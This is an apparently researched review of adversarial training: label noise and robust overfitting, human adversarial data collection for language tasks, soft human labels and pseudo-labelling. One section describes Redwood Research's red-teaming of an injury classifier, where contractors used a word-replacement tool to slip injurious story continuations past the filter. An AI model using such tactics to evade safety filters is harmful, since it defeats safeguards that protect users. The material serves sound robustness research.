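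On RoBERTa, a closely related version of the method cut the success rate of antonym attacks to 33%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy (87.4% compared with 87.7%). But synonym attacks succeeded 28% of the time, so the model had lost most of the protection that synonym training provides.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some antonyms leave the correct answer unchanged. If the premise is "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", replacing "great" with "bad" makes the premise odd, but it still follows that we should do something outdoors. To limit such cases, they chose tasks in which an antonym usually changes the answer and attacked only the classes where this was likely. On a task where antonyms don't usually change the answer, someone would first have to find out which edits do.

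## Whether wrong labels cause robust overfitting

A model that trains for long enough can fit every label in its training set, right or wrong. Dong, Liu and Shang think this explains robust overfitting, because the model eventually fits labels that no longer match the attacked images. Several rival explanations also involve the labels, but they could hold even if every label named the right class.

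### How robust accuracy falls

When Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy jumped after the first learning rate cut at 100 epochs, then fell by about 8 points over the rest of training. When they lowered the learning rate gradually, robust accuracy no longer jumped, but it still declined, and its peak was lower. Larger networks were more robust, but their robust accuracy also declined during training. The robust accuracy of a network trained with TRADES fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

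Rice and colleagues then tried common remedies for overfitting on a smaller network, a ResNet-18:

| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (hides part of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images with pseudo-labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

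Early stopping, with 1,000 held-out images used to choose when to stop, gave 53.1% accuracy, and none of the remedies ended training above that. With the extra images, unlike the other remedies, accuracy swung widely between epochs instead of falling steadily. The steady decline largely disappeared even though an ordinary classifier had labelled the extra images, presumably with some errors, which counts somewhat against the idea that wrong labels cause the decline.

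The four main explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What the model does late in training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | Fits labels that don't match the attacked images | More accurate labels help, and extra wrong labels hurt |
| Memorised hard labels | Becomes certain about images near a class boundary | Softer labels help, mainly on those images |
| Hard examples | Memorises images that it can't classify robustly | Removing those images helps |
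| Lost shared features | Stops using features that several classes share | Soft labels help even if every hard label is right |

### Memorising hard labels

Networks can memorise attacked images even when the labels are meaningless. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and ran adversarial training with the usual budget. With TRADES, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both clean and attacked training images, but standard PGD training failed to converge.

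TRADES has a loss term for clean images, so the network can memorise those first and extend each label to the attacked versions later. PGD training has to fit the attacked images from the start, when its gradients are unstable. PGD training also converged on random labels when Dong, Xu and colleagues started with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the loss on attacked images, so the network had enough capacity to memorise those labels.

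Dong, Xu and colleagues suggest that the same kind of memorisation causes robust overfitting on real labels. Some images lie close to a class boundary, but hard labels train the model to be fully confident about every altered version of them. The researchers call such labels noisy, mainly because the labels assign too much confidence to one class, and explain in a footnote that they don't mean errors in the dataset.

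Their evidence is that robust overfitting did not occur with small perturbation budgets, and that two networks trained from different random starts tended to have high losses on the same images. The rank correlation between the two networks' losses was 0.85, so about 92% of image pairs came out in the same order. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the images rather than the random start, but an image can be hard even if its label is accurate.

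Leaving out images with suspect labels also reduces overfitting. In co-teaching, a method designed for datasets with wrong labels, two networks train together and each selects training images for the other. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 49.60% at the best checkpoint to 48.49% at the end of training, compared with a fall from 47.74% to 41.84% under standard training. The labels stayed hard, so the improvement came from the choice of images.

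### Hard examples

Lee and colleagues argue that attacks make hard examples much harder and easy ones only slightly harder. They prove this for a linear classifier with two classes, measuring difficulty by the size of the loss gradient, which grows with the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class.

Suppose a hard example has a score of 1 and an easy one a score of 4, where 0 is the boundary between the classes. The classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.27 for the hard example and 0.02 for the easy one. An attack that lowers both scores by 1 raises these probabilities to 0.50 and 0.05, so the gap between them grows from 0.25 to 0.45. By the theorem, the gap always grows if the attack moves the scores by less than the two examples' average distance from the boundary and a few other conditions hold.

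In their experiments, an image counts as hard if the model often misclassifies it during training. They removed either the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images:

| Training images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Training on the hard images improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Lee and colleagues explain this by assuming that hard images contain no robust features, so a model can fit their attacked versions only by memorising details of each image. The model reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when they were in the training set, and 0% when they were left out.

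They also trained networks on the 10,000 hardest images alone. Ordinary training gave 77.60% accuracy on clean test images, close to the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training gave only 8.68% robust accuracy, which is below chance, compared with 39.56% for the easiest. Most of the hard images must have correct labels in the dataset, because networks could hardly have reached 77.60% by training on wrong ones. Attacks may still change the true class of these images more often than that of others.

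In another test, Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. Clean accuracy fell, but robust accuracy followed almost the same curve as before. Random labels on the 5,000 easiest images, however, steadily reduced robust accuracy. If wrong labels on hard images caused robust overfitting, adding thousands more should have made it worse. Whether the model memorises right or wrong labels on the hard images seems to matter little for robustness.

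### Difficulty-proportional label smoothing

Removing images has a drawback, because the best number to remove varies with the dataset and the budget. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy improved until about 20% of the images were gone and then began to fall. Lee and colleagues therefore keep the hard images but soften their labels:

1. Train for 90 epochs and record how often the model misclassifies each clean image.
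2. Rescale these counts to a difficulty d, from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest.
3. Give the labelled class a probability of 1 − (1 − λ)d and divide the rest equally among the other classes.
4. Use the new label both to guide the attack and as the training target.

With λ = 0.6, for example, the easiest image keeps its hard label, an image of difficulty 0.5 gets 0.8 for its labelled class, and the hardest gets 0.6.

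The table gives accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong automated attack, after PGD training with a budget of 8/255. The uniform smoothing has the same average strength as the difficulty-proportional smoothing.

| Dataset | Hard labels | Hardest 10% removed | Uniform smoothing | Difficulty-proportional smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36% | 28.05% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
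| SVHN | 35.20% | 40.87% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
| STL-10 (photographs in ten classes) | 33.12% | 33.15% | 32.05% | 34.75% |

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed (87.13% compared with 87.19%). The gain fell to 1.1 points with TRADES and to 0.55 points with TRADES and weight perturbation. On SVHN, the method gained almost 24 points under PGD but only 7 under the stronger attack, so much of the PGD gain probably came from gradient masking.

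This method and uniform smoothing soften the labels by the same total amount, so the benefit came from softening the labels of hard images in particular. The new labels don't show which other class an image resembles, so that information isn't needed for a gain of about two points.

### Features that classes share

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang propose that hard labels make a model discard useful features. Wheels, for example, help a model rule out every CIFAR-10 class except cars and trucks, but they also raise the score for "truck" when the picture shows a car. Early in training, relying on wheels still reduces the loss. Once the loss is low, a hard label penalises even a small probability for "truck", so the model relies less on wheels and more on features that only cars have. It then has fewer features left when an attack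 disrupts some of them.

To test this, they measured how much the classes overlap in the features a model uses. For each class, they multiplied each feature's strength by its weight for that class and averaged the results over attacked test images. They compared every pair of classes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, and added up the positive values, so a higher total means more overlap.

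| Training budget | Sharing, best checkpoint | Sharing, end | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

Feature sharing fell along with robust accuracy. With soft labels from a teacher, neither fell much. Wei and colleagues also note that the drop in accuracy shrinks at very large perturbation budgets, from 5.3 to 3.2 points. They explain that the model learns fewer shared features at these budgets and so has fewer to lose. But the drop hardly changes relative to the best accuracy, at about 11%, 12% and 10% for the three budgets.

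The loss of sharing could be a result of overfitting rather than its cause. It also occurs in catastrophic overfitting, where the total fell to 2.1, although that failure comes from one-step attacks. A direct test would force a model to keep its shared features while training on hard labels.

Their theory shows that accurate labels can cause harm. In its example, every hard label is correct, and each of three classes has one feature of its own and one that it shares with each of the other two. Above a certain budget, adversarial training gives the shared features no weight, even though using them would make the right answer more likely under attack. Label smoothing raises the budget at which this happens. But the theory describes only the end result of training, so it doesn't explain why a model would learn shared features first and drop them later.

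### Random wrong labels that help

Zhang et al. found that adding wrong labels with NoiLIn reduced robust overfitting, the opposite of what should happen if wrong labels cause it. NoiLIn randomly changes some labels in every epoch, starting with 5% of them. Whenever robust accuracy on held-out images declines over a ten-epoch window, it increases the share by a tenth of its current value, up to 60%.

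The wrong labels help only as training targets. When Zhang et al. changed only the labels that guide the attack, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. An attack meant to move a cat image away from "truck" tends to push it further into the cat region, which makes it an easy training image.

The table compares NoiLIn with label smoothing, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

| Training target | Best | End of training |
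|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 48.09% | 43.30% |
| Smoothing of 0.1 | 48.60% | 43.44% |
| Smoothing that increases on NoiLIn's schedule | 48.68% | 45.23% |
| Random wrong labels (NoiLIn) | 48.74% | 47.93% |

The last two rows have almost the same labels on average. If 40% of labels are wrong, a picture of a cat is labelled "cat" in 60% of epochs and as each other class in about 4.4%. A smoothed label can give the classes those same probabilities in every epoch. For a fixed image and model, the cross-entropy loss is also the same on average. Yet random labels reduced the decline from 4.79 points to 0.81, while smoothing reduced it only to 3.45. The comparison is imperfect because NoiLIn also uses the wrong labels in its attacks, but Zhang et al. got very similar results when they changed only the training targets.

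The randomness therefore seems to act as a regulariser, something that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, because a model can't memorise a label that keeps changing. Zhang et al. give a similar explanation, that the model sees more varied data, but acknowledge that they can't fully explain the effect. The best checkpoint improved by only 0.65 points, so on this network the method mostly prevents a decline that early stopping would also avoid.

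### When the dataset itself is wrong

By contrast, wrong labels that stay the same make a model vulnerable if it fits them all and the images form tight clusters, as Sanyal and colleagues prove in *How benign is benign overfitting?* If a cluster of cats contains one image labelled "dog", an attacker can change any other cat in the cluster into that image, which the model has learned to call a dog. With 100 equally common clusters and 1% of labels wrong, about 76,000 training images are enough for a 95% chance that every cluster contains a wrong label. However, the attack requires clusters no wider than the largest change the attacker can make, and ordinary photographs are rarely that similar.

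In their experiments with ordinary training on a simple digit task, the network had learned the correct labels but not the wrong ones after 20 steps, and few attacks succeeded. By step 160, it had learned the wrong labels too, and the successful adversarial examples lay close to the mislabelled images. This resembles robust overfitting, and early stopping helps for the same reason.

Adversarial training resists wrong labels better than ordinary training does, at least for a time. Sanyal and colleagues gave 15% of the MNIST training images random labels. An ordinary network fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, of which 994 had random labels. But about 8,100 of the 60,000 training images must have had wrong labels, since about a tenth of the random labels would be correct by chance. The adversarially trained network had therefore still learned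 roughly seven in eight of the wrong labels.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, attribute this resistance to a smoothing effect. A plausible reason is that a model trained to give the same answer in a whole region around each image has more difficulty fitting a single exception. The same resistance also keeps the model from learning rare but correctly labelled images, such as those of an unusual kind of cat. Sanyal and colleagues think this is partly why robust models have lower clean accuracy.

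### Wrong or too confident

Most of this evidence can't separate the effect of wrong labels from that of overconfident ones, because larger budgets make both problems worse and a good soft label corrects both. The more useful experiments change one factor and hold another constant. Lee and colleagues kept the total amount of smoothing the same and found that smoothing works best on hard images. When they made the labels of hard images wrong, robust accuracy barely changed. Both results suggest that overconfidence on hard images matters more than wrong classes, at least on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget.

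Overconfidence doesn't fully explain robust overfitting either. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that smoothing every label by up to 0.4 changed robust accuracy by less than one percentage point under a 1,000-step PGD attack. Gowal and colleagues smoothed only the pseudo-labels of their extra images, expecting this to offset the classifier's mistakes, but robustness got worse. Weight perturbation nearly stops the decline in robust accuracy while keeping every hard label. Inaccurate labels may contribute to robust overfitting, but they don't cause it unless the model can also memorise them.

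Dong, Liu and Shang did relabel attacked images, using a teacher's predictions, and this nearly ended robust overfitting. But their labels were also softer than the inherited ones, so the result fits both explanations. None of these studies tested whether labels from people would reduce the overfitting. A direct test could use one fixed set of attacked images, since ordinary training on such a set is enough to cause overfitting. People would then need to label each image only once. With 5,000 images and 20 answers for each, that would take 100,000 judgements. Identical networks would train on the same images with different labels. Suppose 14 of the 20 people see a cat in an attacked picture of a cat, five see a dog and one sees a deer:

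| Label | Cat | Dog | Deer | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class that most people choose | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human soft label | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Same confidence, spread evenly | 0.70 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Model-made soft label | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.014 |

The first two labels differ only for images that most people assign to a new class. If replacing the first with the second removed the overfitting, wrong classes would be the cause. If the evenly spread label worked as well as the human soft label, the cause would be the label's confidence. If the human soft label did better, the other classes that the image resembles would matter, as the account based on shared features suggests. The last row would show whether a model's labels can replace human ones.

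Another group could train on one human answer per image, drawn at random each epoch. Its labels would match the human soft labels on average, so any difference in outcome would come from the randomness. The results would still need to be confirmed in full adversarial training, where the attacks change as the model learns.

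## Whether human labelling gives better models

An attack written from scratch has no original label to copy, so a person has to label it. Much of the experience with human-labelled adversarial examples therefore comes from adversarial data collection for text. People write and label inputs that fool a current model, and developers then train on them. Models trained this way usually resist similar attacks better, but often don't improve in other ways.

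### How adversarial data collection works

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used the method for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text follows from another. The writer reads a short passage and writes a sentence that is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given the passage. One round works like this:

1. The researchers give the writer a passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect".
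2. The writer composes a sentence to fit that label.
3. The model classifies the sentence, and the writer sees the probability of each label. If the model chooses the target label, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds.
4. If the model chooses another label, the writer explains what may have misled it.
5. Two other people check the label, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. The checkers can overrule the writer. If they and the writer still can't agree, the researchers discard the example.
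6. The researchers train a new model on these examples and older data, then start the next round against it.

The check in step 5 catches cases where the model only seemed to be fooled. If a writer gets the label wrong and the model gets it right, the result looks the same as a successful attack. In one example, the passage describes melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, and the writer's sentence recommends them for ranged combat too. The model classified the sentence as following from the passage. One checker labelled it "definitely incorrect", another labelled it "neither", and the third agreed with the first, which confirmed the model's error.

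The model disagreed with the writer on 18.54% of all examples, but the checkers confirmed an error on only 9.52%. Almost half of the disagreements failed the check, either because the model was right or because people couldn't agree on the answer. The share confirmed as model errors was 62% in the first round and about 49% in each of the next two, when writers faced stronger models. A stronger model makes fewer real errors, while writers presumably mislabel sentences about as often as before, so checking becomes more important as models improve.

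Nobody checked the examples that the model got right, about four fifths of the total, and they went into the training set with the writer's label. The writer and the model had independently arrived at the same answer, which lowers the risk that the label is wrong. The test sets contain only confirmed model errors.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

The table shows BERT's accuracy on the test set from each round and on SNLI and MNLI, two ordinary datasets for the same task. Random guessing would give 33% on the three adversarial sets.

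| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI only | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| With round 1 added | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| With rounds 1 and 2 added | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| With all three rounds added | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 90.9% | 85.6% |

The first figure is zero because the round 1 test set consists of sentences that this model got wrong. Training on human attacks from one round helped much less against attacks from later rounds. Training on round 1 raised accuracy by 44 points on round 1 but by only half a point on round 3, which also drew on new kinds of text, such as news and fiction. Accuracy on the ordinary datasets hardly changed.

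*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) addresses this weakness by generating new attacks that imitate human-written ones from an early round. It then evaluates the retrained model on human-written attacks from later rounds, a fairer test of future robustness than held-out examples from the early round.

Some of the improvement came from learning the habits of particular writers. Nie and colleagues kept certain writers' work out of the training data. Before adversarial training, BERT scored 19.9% on those writers' sentences and 19.8% on the full test set. After training on all three rounds, it scored 46.3% on their sentences and 50.5% on the full set.

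### A randomised comparison

Adding rounds of data makes the training set larger as well as more adversarial. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups to separate the two effects. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a similar language model), and the third saw no model. Every worker read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the answers. All workers received 75 cents for the five questions, and the first two groups earned another 15 cents for each question that the model got wrong.

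The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the BERT experiment. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of questions from the same writers, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third contained questions from people who saw no model. All three had the same number of questions about each passage, so neither size nor topic could explain a difference.

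The table shows how often RoBERTa, trained on each set, gave exactly the right answer. The first three test sets are themselves adversarial.

| Test set | Fooled BERT | Random sample of attempts | Written with no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| Questions written to fool BERT | 30.2% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| DROP (questions that need arithmetic or counting) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
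| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests but worsened them on most others. The same pattern held for BERT, which did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions rather than adversarial ones, by more than 10 points on 6 of them.

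Mixing the adversarial questions with older data did not always prevent the damage. RoBERTa scored 61.9% on SQuAD after training on 23,100 existing questions. Adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered the score to 58.2%, while adding the same number of ordinary questions raised it to 66.6%. Adding the random sample of attempts raised it to 65.3%.

The transfer was poor partly because the bonus changed what people asked about. BERT was good at finding dates and people, so writers avoided asking about them. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Training on the successful attacks therefore gives a model fewer examples of the kinds of questions people commonly ask.

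Wrong labels may also help to explain why the random sample usually gave better models than the successful attacks, a result that Kaushik and colleagues describe as the process mattering more than success. They did not test this explanation. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions, and the researchers threw out all the work of anyone who failed too many checks. As with edited film reviews, the successful attacks probably contain a larger share of wrong labels than the full set of attempts.

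### Twenty rounds

One round may be too few. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on natural language inference, with two possible answers instead of three. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages, from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday.

The researchers compared three ways of collecting data, each with 550 new sentences per round. One group of writers saw no model, another attacked a model that never changed, and a third attacked a model that was retrained after every round. In all three groups, three other workers labelled each sentence without seeing the writer's answer. The researchers kept the sentence if all three agreed. Otherwise they asked two more workers and kept it if four of the five agreed. They kept about 70% of the sentences written without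 a model, compared with 63% of those written against the changing model.

For the main test, researchers wrote 1,000 sentences about the same ten passages without a model to attack, then removed 21 on which crowdworkers did not clearly agree with the intended answer. After four rounds, ordinary data gave the most accurate model. By round 20, data collected against the changing model gave higher accuracy than ordinary data. The model trained on it scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors, which implies about 79% accuracy with ordinary data. People scored 93.2%.

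The adversarial sentences were longer and more varied, and they contained fewer clues that give away the label. A classifier that saw the sentence without the passage guessed the label correctly 75.4% of the time for ordinary data and 69.7% for the data from the changing model. Harder and more varied examples may be difficult to learn from in small numbers, which would explain the slow start.

The data also helped a model that nobody had attacked. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, a different language model, on each dataset, it reached 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data from the fixed model and 85.8% with data from the changing one. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still judged a smaller adversarial dataset to be better value than a larger ordinary one.

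### Why the studies disagree

| | Nie and colleagues | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Model that writers attacked | Retrained each round | Fixed | Retrained each round, or fixed for comparison |
| Labels that other people checked | Apparent model errors | About 20% | All |
| Older training data | Mixed in | Tested with and without | Used first, to train the starting model |
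| Main non-adversarial test | Existing datasets | 12 outside datasets | New sentences about the training passages |

The number of rounds explains part of the disagreement. If the model stays fixed, writers can keep using a trick that works. Retraining the model makes old tricks fail, so writers have to find new ones and the data gradually covers more of the task. Kaushik and colleagues stopped after one round, and ordinary data also gave better models in the early rounds of the longer study.

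The choice of test set probably matters more. Wallace and colleagues tested their models on new sentences about passages the models had already studied, with roughly 700 training sentences for each passage. They also used two outside test sets, HANS and part of MNLI. The models from all three groups did about as well on these as the model they had started from. The 20 rounds of attacks therefore gave broader coverage of ten passages but no measurable benefit on the outside test sets, which is consistent with the single-round result on question answering.

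The two controlled comparisons measure the benefit of asking people for difficult inputs. They don't isolate the value of a human label, because the ordinary data had human labels too. Adversarial NLI provides an estimate of how many labels would be wrong without a second opinion, and for apparent model errors it could be close to half.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried the method on a task in which every missed case counts as a catastrophic failure. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a language model continued short story excerpts by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any continuation that introduced an injury or made an existing one worse than the excerpt implied. Injuries included illness, death and any harm at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

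People labelled all the data. Most were contractors, although Redwood's staff labelled some excerpts and corrected mistakes. They answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" to whether the continuation contained an injury, and training treated "Unsure" as "Yes". This makes sense when missing an injury is much worse than blocking a harmless sentence. Most of the training examples (89%) had only one label.

After training on ordinary fan fiction, the classifier went through three rounds of attacks:

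1. Contractors wrote stories with injuries that the classifier rated as less than 5% likely to contain one.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased these stories, and the researchers kept the versions that still got past the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

The labels from the first two rounds are a good argument for having examples labelled independently. Writers could submit a story only if they believed that it contained an injury. Yet labellers who didn't know where the stories came from found an injury in only 46% of the 1,492 stories in the training set. Among the 12,514 paraphrases, the share was 21%, even though GPT-3 was instructed to preserve any injury. If the paraphrases drew evenly on the original stories, copying each story's label to its paraphrases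 would have mislabelled at least 25% of them. Keeping only paraphrases that the classifier considered safe favoured those that really were safe.

For the final test, contractors attacked each version of the classifier with the rewriting tool. Two other contractors labelled each attack, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed an injury in 84% of the attacks. Labellers disagreed on 10.2% of adversarial stories, compared with 0.39% of ordinary ones, so a single label is far less reliable for an attack than for ordinary text.

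In a smaller experiment, contractors with the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the adversarially trained one. Contractors without it needed 20 and 44 minutes, respectively. The 44-minute average is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes, but the increase from 20 minutes is clear.

Adversarial training didn't change performance on ordinary stories. Among 2,447 continuations with injuries, the classifier missed two before the training and two after. The original classifier was already this reliable because Ziegler and colleagues used a very strict threshold, blocking any continuation that scored above roughly 0.2%. That also blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations, but the generator could produce another, and people liked the filtered stories as much as the unfiltered ones.

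### Redwood's later reassessment

Ziegler, posting as dmz, was more critical of the project a few months later in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, but they fell well short. He also regretted that Redwood's first announcement had sounded too positive.

A colleague had since used the rewriting tool to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, which was low enough to pass. The attack took about 40 minutes to find.

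The classifier also learned little from the human labels. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of the held-out attacks from the rewriting tool as safe, although people had found injuries in about two thirds of them. It was a small model, with 304 million parameters, and was trained on only about 6,000 human-written attacks. The doubled attack times therefore came from small shifts in very low scores. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks and to give higher injury scores to anything similar.

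Redwood's instructions to the contractors were another problem. They were to lower the score as far as possible while keeping an injury in the story, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a vague reference to someone's throat having been cut the day before. These cases are the hardest to label and the least important to catch. Ziegler proposed rewarding people for more blatant failures. Contractors also kept repeating simple tricks that worked, so Ziegler proposed retraining the model much more often. Wallace and colleagues' results support frequent retraining, at least for new examples about familiar passages.

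Ziegler did not regard the project as evidence that adversarial training can't work, because a larger model or better-designed attacks might have changed the outcome. We also don't know how much the extra labelling improved the classifier, because Redwood never trained one on the writers' own labels for comparison.

### Soft labels from many people

With images, people can also provide soft labels. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, an average of 51 per image. Each person chose one of the ten classes, and the share of people choosing a class became its probability in the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H.

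These labellers all saw unaltered photographs, so their labels can show that a blurry cat might be a dog, but not what an attack does to the picture.

Peterson and colleagues took eight networks already trained on the standard CIFAR-10 training set and trained them further on the test images, with either hard labels or human soft labels. They held out a different tenth of the images each time for evaluation. They used no adversarial training. The table shows accuracy under FGSM, the one-step attack, with a budget of 4/255, half the usual size.

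| Network | Hard labels | Human soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 7% | 8% |
| DenseNet | 17% | 19% |
| PyramidNet | 22% | 19% |
| ResNet | 15% | 23% |
| ResNeXt | 25% | 24% |
| Wide ResNet | 24% | 35% |
| ResNet (preactivation) | 17% | 29% |
| Shake-Shake | 39% | 39% |

Accuracy improved for five of the eight networks, and the average rose from about 21% to 24.5%. Under PGD, accuracy fell to 0% with hard labels and 1% with human labels. The loss rose more slowly with human labels, which Peterson and colleagues take as a sign that the networks were harder to attack. But a model can also have a lower loss because it is less confident in its wrong answers. An accuracy of 1% is no protection, and Peterson and colleagues did not try stronger attacks (AutoAttack came out a year later).

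Human labels helped more clearly on unaltered images. When the networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10H, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images. On photographs of related but unfamiliar things, such as zebras for the class "horse", it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%.

Much of this kind of benefit may not require a separate human label for each image. Peterson and colleagues also tried giving every image in a class the same soft label, the average of people's answers for that class. For the preactivation ResNet, the loss on a new set of CIFAR-like images was 0.61 with hard labels, 0.49 with individual human labels and 0.47 with class averages. The lowest loss, 0.42, came from drawing one label at random from people's answers in each epoch. This fits NoiLIn's evidence that changing the label during training can work better than keeping a soft label fixed.

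### Fewer people, more detailed answers

Even fifty votes can misrepresent an image, because if everyone is 51% sure that it shows a cat and 49% sure that it shows a dog, they will all choose "cat" and the label will be 100% cat. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) therefore asked each person to name the most likely class and, optionally, a second, with a probability for each, and to mark any classes they considered impossible. If someone answers 70% truck and 20% car, and rules out everything else except ship and aeroplane, those two get 5% each.

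With about six people per image, these labels gave results similar to those from 51 votes. The drawback is that each answer took much longer. Robustness was also similar, but the only measure was the loss under FGSM:

| Labels | FGSM loss, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Hard | 15.5 ± 7.5 |
| Uniform | 10.2 ± 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10H, 51 people | 8.8 ± 1.8 |
| Probabilities from about 6 people | 8.9 ± 1.6 |

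Uniform labels achieved more than three quarters of the reduction that CIFAR-10H did, and the intervals overlap. Most of the apparent gain could therefore come just from the labels being soft, without any information from people about the image.

Human answers may be most useful for finding the images that need a soft label. Peterson and colleagues found that most of the disagreement was in about 30% of the images. Collins and colleagues chose mainly such images for their dataset, and models did much worse on them. For models trained with hard labels, the loss measured against human answers was 2.03 on a general sample and 4.46 on the ambiguous one. Some increase is inevitable, because even a perfect prediction has a higher loss when the label is more spread out. With ten classes, this can add at most 2.30, and only if people's answers went from unanimous to completely random. The increase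 was 2.43, so the models' predictions must also have been further from people's answers on these images.

Nobody in these two studies labelled attacked images, but labelling a fixed set would cost fairly little. Peterson and colleagues paid $1.50 for 200 judgements, or 0.75 cents each. At that rate, the 100,000 judgements needed to test whether human labels reduce robust overfitting would cost $750. At $15 an hour, the rate Kaushik and colleagues aimed for, they would cost about $1,900. Collecting 51 judgements per example for a full training run would cost about $3.8 million, even at 0.75 cents each.

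## Whether models can do the labelling

Models can label data much faster than people, but whether their labels are good enough for adversarial training depends on the task. Image classifiers are good at naming the main object in an ordinary photograph. It is harder to judge whether a disguised request to a chatbot is harmful, and people often disagree about it.

### Pseudo-labels for ordinary photographs

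A model can resist nearly every attack on its training images and still fail on new ones. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of almost 100% on its training images but only 46% on test images. More training images help, and photographs are easy to find online, but labelling them costs money. Pseudo-labelling avoids most of this cost:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, with no adversarial training.
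2. Have it predict the class of each unlabelled image.
3. Run adversarial training on all the images. The attacked version of each image inherits its label, whether a person or the classifier supplied it.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, measured how much robustness this loses compared with true labels. They kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and hid those of 32,000 others. On SVHN, they kept 1,000 and hid 60,000. The table gives accuracy under a 20-step attack, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on SVHN.

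| Training data | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| Extra images with pseudo-labels | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| Extra images with true labels | 55.5% | 86.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the pseudo-labelled images added almost 22 points (21.7 in the paper's abstract). According to the abstract, this is over 95% of the gain from true labels, but the figures in the table work out to 94% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for SVHN. The method also used a second loss term, similar to the divergence term in TRADES.

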